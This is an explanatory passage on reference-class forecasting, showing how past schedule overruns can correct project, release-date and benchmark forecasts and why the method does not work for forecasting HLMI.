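Reference-class forecasting suits data centers best, because they are construction projects and companies have finished many of them. It also suits a laboratory's own schedules if the laboratory keeps a record of past projects. Suppose ten projects took 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.0 times as long as their teams had forecast. Eight of the ten took no more than 1.6 times the forecast, so a team that accepts a 20 percent risk of being late should extend a six-month forecast to 9.6 months, or to 7.5 months if it accepts a 50 percent risk. The record has to include abandoned projects, because leaving them out makes the work look quicker than it is.

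Outsiders can also use a reference class to correct the release dates that companies announce. They need only a list of past announced dates that someone compiled without looking for failures, not the company's cooperation or an opinion about its honesty. The list should separate forecasts for the next few months from those for several years ahead, because the errors may not grow in proportion to the wait.

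Forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead are harder to correct. Results are already in for many of them, and forecasters can check new ones quickly, but the errors tend to share a cause. Thirty benchmarks may therefore provide only as much evidence as a few independent cases, and a correction that worked in a year of fast progress could make forecasts worse in a slow one. Forecasters who use such a correction should recalculate it whenever new results come in and keep the forecast range wide.

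The procedure doesn't suit HLMI, or any single breakthrough that nobody knows how to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes to check its methods against. The forecasts are also unstable. Researchers' median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a multiplier that suited the first set of answers might not have suited the second.
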